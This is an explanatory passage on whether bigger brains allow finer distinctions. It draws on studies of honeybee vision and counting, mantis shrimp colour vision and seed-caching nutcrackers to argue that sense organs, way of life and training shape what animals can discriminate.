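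Chittka and Niven (2009), in *Are Bigger Brains Better?*, argue that bigger brains are mostly not better. Despite their small brains, bees navigate over long distances, communicate the location of food, and can learn rules such as "choose the one that matches". Simulations suggest that some seemingly advanced abilities, including simple counting, need very few neurons. Large animals also need larger brains partly because they have bigger neurons and more muscle to control.

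According to Chittka and Niven, much of the extra tissue in a large brain repeats the same circuits. This repetition can make perception more precise and detailed, and let the brain process and store more at once. If so, a larger brain would mainly make finer distinctions of the same kinds. The argument is plausible, but it draws on a review of many separate findings, and few experiments give the same discrimination task to animals with different brain sizes.

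Sense organs often explain the measured differences between species in what they can distinguish. Honeybees can resolve stripes only if each one is at least about two degrees wide, whereas people with normal sight can resolve stripes about a sixtieth of a degree wide. A bee's eye has only a few thousand lenses, so finer detail is lost before it reaches the brain. But bees also see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that look plain to us. Because they distinguish some things that we merge, their partition of the visible world is not a coarsening of ours, even though it is much coarser in most ways.

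Having more types of receptor doesn't guarantee finer distinctions either. Mantis shrimps have twelve types of colour receptor, and people have three. In *A Different Form of Color Vision in Mantis Shrimp*, Thoen, How and colleagues (2014) trained mantis shrimps to choose between lights of different wavelengths. The animals needed a difference of 12 to 25 nanometres to tell the lights apart, while people can detect a difference of 1 to 4. The researchers suggest that mantis shrimps don't compare signals from different receptors the way other animals do, which would make colour recognition less precise but reduce the processing it takes.

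An animal's way of life also affects which distinctions it keeps. Clark's nutcrackers survive the winter on seeds they buried in thousands of places. Olson, Kamil and colleagues (1995) compared them with three related birds in *Performance of Four Seed-Caching Corvid Species in Operant Tests of Nonspatial and Spatial Memory*. The nutcrackers were better at remembering locations, but not at remembering colours. A single measure of brain size can't explain both results. Comparing many species is also difficult because related species share much of their evolutionary history, so they don't count as independent tests.

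Even in one species, an apparent limit on what a small brain can count may depend on the training. In *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee* (2009), Gross, Pahl and colleagues taught bees to match pictures by the number of items in them. The bees could tell three items from four, but not four from five or six. In *Surpassing the Subitizing Threshold* (2019), Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues tried two ways of training bees to distinguish four items from larger numbers. Bees that got only sugar for right choices failed to learn the task, but those that also got a bitter liquid for wrong choices learned it and could then tell four from five.
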